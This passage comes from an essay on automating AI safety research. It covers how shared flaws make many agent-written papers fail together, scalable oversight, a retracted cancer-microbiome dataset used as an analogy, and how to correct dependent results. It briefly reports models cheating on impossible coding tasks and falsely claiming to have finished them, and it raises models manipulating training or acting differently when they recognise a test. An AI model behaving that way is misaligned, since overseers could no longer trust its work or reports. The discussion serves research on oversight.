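Real dependence is harder to describe than this. Bowkis and colleagues trace it to agents that share weights and training, human reviewers who share biases, and shared methods and assumptions. They warn that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. For example, a third paper might be wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong but not both. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same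 time.

Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make all this worse. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the tested model can see it. People will have more papers to review and may be unable to follow some of the arguments. As evidence that current models are unreliable on hard tasks, they cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. They accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

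In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Here a wrong assessment could release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake.

### Proposed remedies and objections

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at this kind of judgement. One is to train them on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to the harder task, but nobody can measure whether it does without a way to check that task. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a judgement into smaller questions that people can answer, for example by having two models debate. Existing versions have no good way to combine correlated answers.

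They also suggest testing agents on forecasts of correlated events, and having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them. A more unusual idea is for agents to replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to convey its findings. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and the agents that designed them would be scored on how well it did. People could read a few studies properly, but this score would reward agents for reproducing the original conclusions even when those were wrong. The method would help with shared flaws only if the new studies also used new evaluators.

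Chen and colleagues argue that their kind of work is "comparatively safe to automate", because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. A version with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), attributes this safety to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead. That wording is better because it doesn't call the benchmark objective. Setting a benchmark in advance stops agents from persuading a reviewer that a failed method worked, but people still chose the benchmark and wrote its rules, and a rule can measure the wrong thing every time, as Open-Prompt-Injection shows.

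In both versions, the researchers say that the results may not extend to research without measurable goals, and that benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use. They did not test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and they checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They also note that agents have nothing to optimise against when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They and Bowkis and colleagues largely agree on this narrower claim.

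Critics of Bowkis and colleagues have argued that people will know some of the agents' papers are bad and give all of them less weight, so the main harm will be wasted effort, with less overconfidence than Bowkis and colleagues predict. This is plausible, but the discount has to apply to the whole group of papers that share a weakness, not to each paper separately. If people cut each paper's likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5 and still multiply the ratios, ten papers give a combined ratio of 58 and a hundred give one with 18 digits.

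Another objection is that part of the problem is more measurable than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers who test physical systems such as driverless cars list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests have covered. Evaluators could do the same for AI models, which would replace some broad judgements with counts. These counts would not show how to combine correlated evidence, or whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

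### The cancer-microbiome dataset

In cancer research, a shared dataset proved flawed after others had built on it. In 2020, a team reported that 33 types of cancer each had a distinctive mix of microbes, and that machine-learning programs could use these differences to tell the cancers apart almost perfectly. The team had searched for microbial DNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from tumours, and other researchers could download the resulting counts. At least a dozen later studies based findings on those counts, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*.

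Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) and found two serious errors. Most of the DNA the team had counted as bacterial was human, largely because of errors in the reference database of genomes. A step that transformed the raw counts also gave different cancers different values, even for microbes nobody had detected. A program could therefore identify a cancer from a microbe that wasn't there, and a held-out part of the same transformed data would have contained the same false pattern. Gihawi and colleagues concluded that the errors affected the original report and more than a dozen later studies.

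A later recount of 5,734 samples, using a cleaner database, found that many of the original counts were more than 1,000 times too high. The recount still found some microbes, so the errors do not show that tumours contain none.

The original authors defended their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, arguing that the patterns persist under many methods of analysis, that a separate and carefully decontaminated set of patients confirmed them within months, and that laboratories around the world have since published supporting work. This evidence varies in strength. A study that downloaded the disputed counts adds no independent evidence, wherever it was done. Reanalyzing the same genetic data with new software could reveal human DNA that was counted as bacterial, but might miss bacteria that entered the samples from laboratory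 chemicals. A study of new patients, with its own samples and analysis, is much better evidence, provided that the analysis did not use the same faulty database.

*Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* recounts that the 2020 paper was retracted in 2024, and that a later paper on prognosis and drug response, built on the same framework, was retracted in 2025. Austin and Korem continued part of the argument by defending the kind of transformation that the reanalysis had criticised, and Salzberg (2025) replied in *Reply to Austin and Korem* that they had misstated the criticism. Their dispute does not account for the human DNA in the counts, so it could not restore the original findings.

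### Tracing and correcting dependent results

When somebody finds a flaw, the list of shared parts identifies the first set of affected results. The next step is to find work that used those results, then work that used that work, until nothing new turns up. Citations alone are a poor guide because many papers cite a study without using its data. In the cancer case, the key information was who had downloaded the counts. For agents, it also includes which reports each one read before choosing its experiment. A forum can log this reading automatically.

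The right correction depends on how a result used the faulty part.

| How the result depends on the flaw | Correction |
|---|---|
| A faulty grader scored its answers | Regrade the stored answers of every method, including the baseline |
| Faulty code or data changed the trained model | Retrain the model and test it again |
| It copied a number from an affected paper | Replace the number and redo the comparison |
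| A faulty score suggested the idea, but a sound evaluator tested it | Keep the result and note where the idea came from |
| An overall safety assessment relies on it | Work out the assessment again |

Regrading the stored answers by whether the model followed the hidden instruction would take little compute, but it may not be enough to correct the prompt-injection result from August. If nobody kept the answers, retraining all 151 methods at about 30 minutes each would take roughly 75 hours on one graphics processor. But on Guo and colleagues' sample, regrading would lower the untrained model's score from about 30% to 2%. Chen and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model scored below 5%, so by their own rule they would need to replace this one.

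Regrading also covers only the methods that the agents tried. They chose many of these in response to the faulty scores, and might have tried others if the scores had been correct. Regrading can show whether the winning method works, but finding the best method would take a new search.

A team should withdraw a result that it can neither regrade nor rerun, or whose main claim no longer holds. The report should stay available with the reason for its withdrawal, so that others can trace what relied on it. If the claim still holds but the effect is smaller, a correction that gives the old and new numbers is enough. Listing the results that somebody checked and found unaffected saves later readers from repeating the work.

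A correction has to appear wherever agents read the old score. In the August study, each agent began every round in a fresh session with a memory file of its earlier attempts, and consulted a shared forum, a leaderboard and a literature survey. Correcting only the published paper would leave the old score in all four sources. A warning beside an unchanged score, as on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, may not help if an agent reads only the number. The score itself has to change, and agents that are still running need to restart from corrected files.
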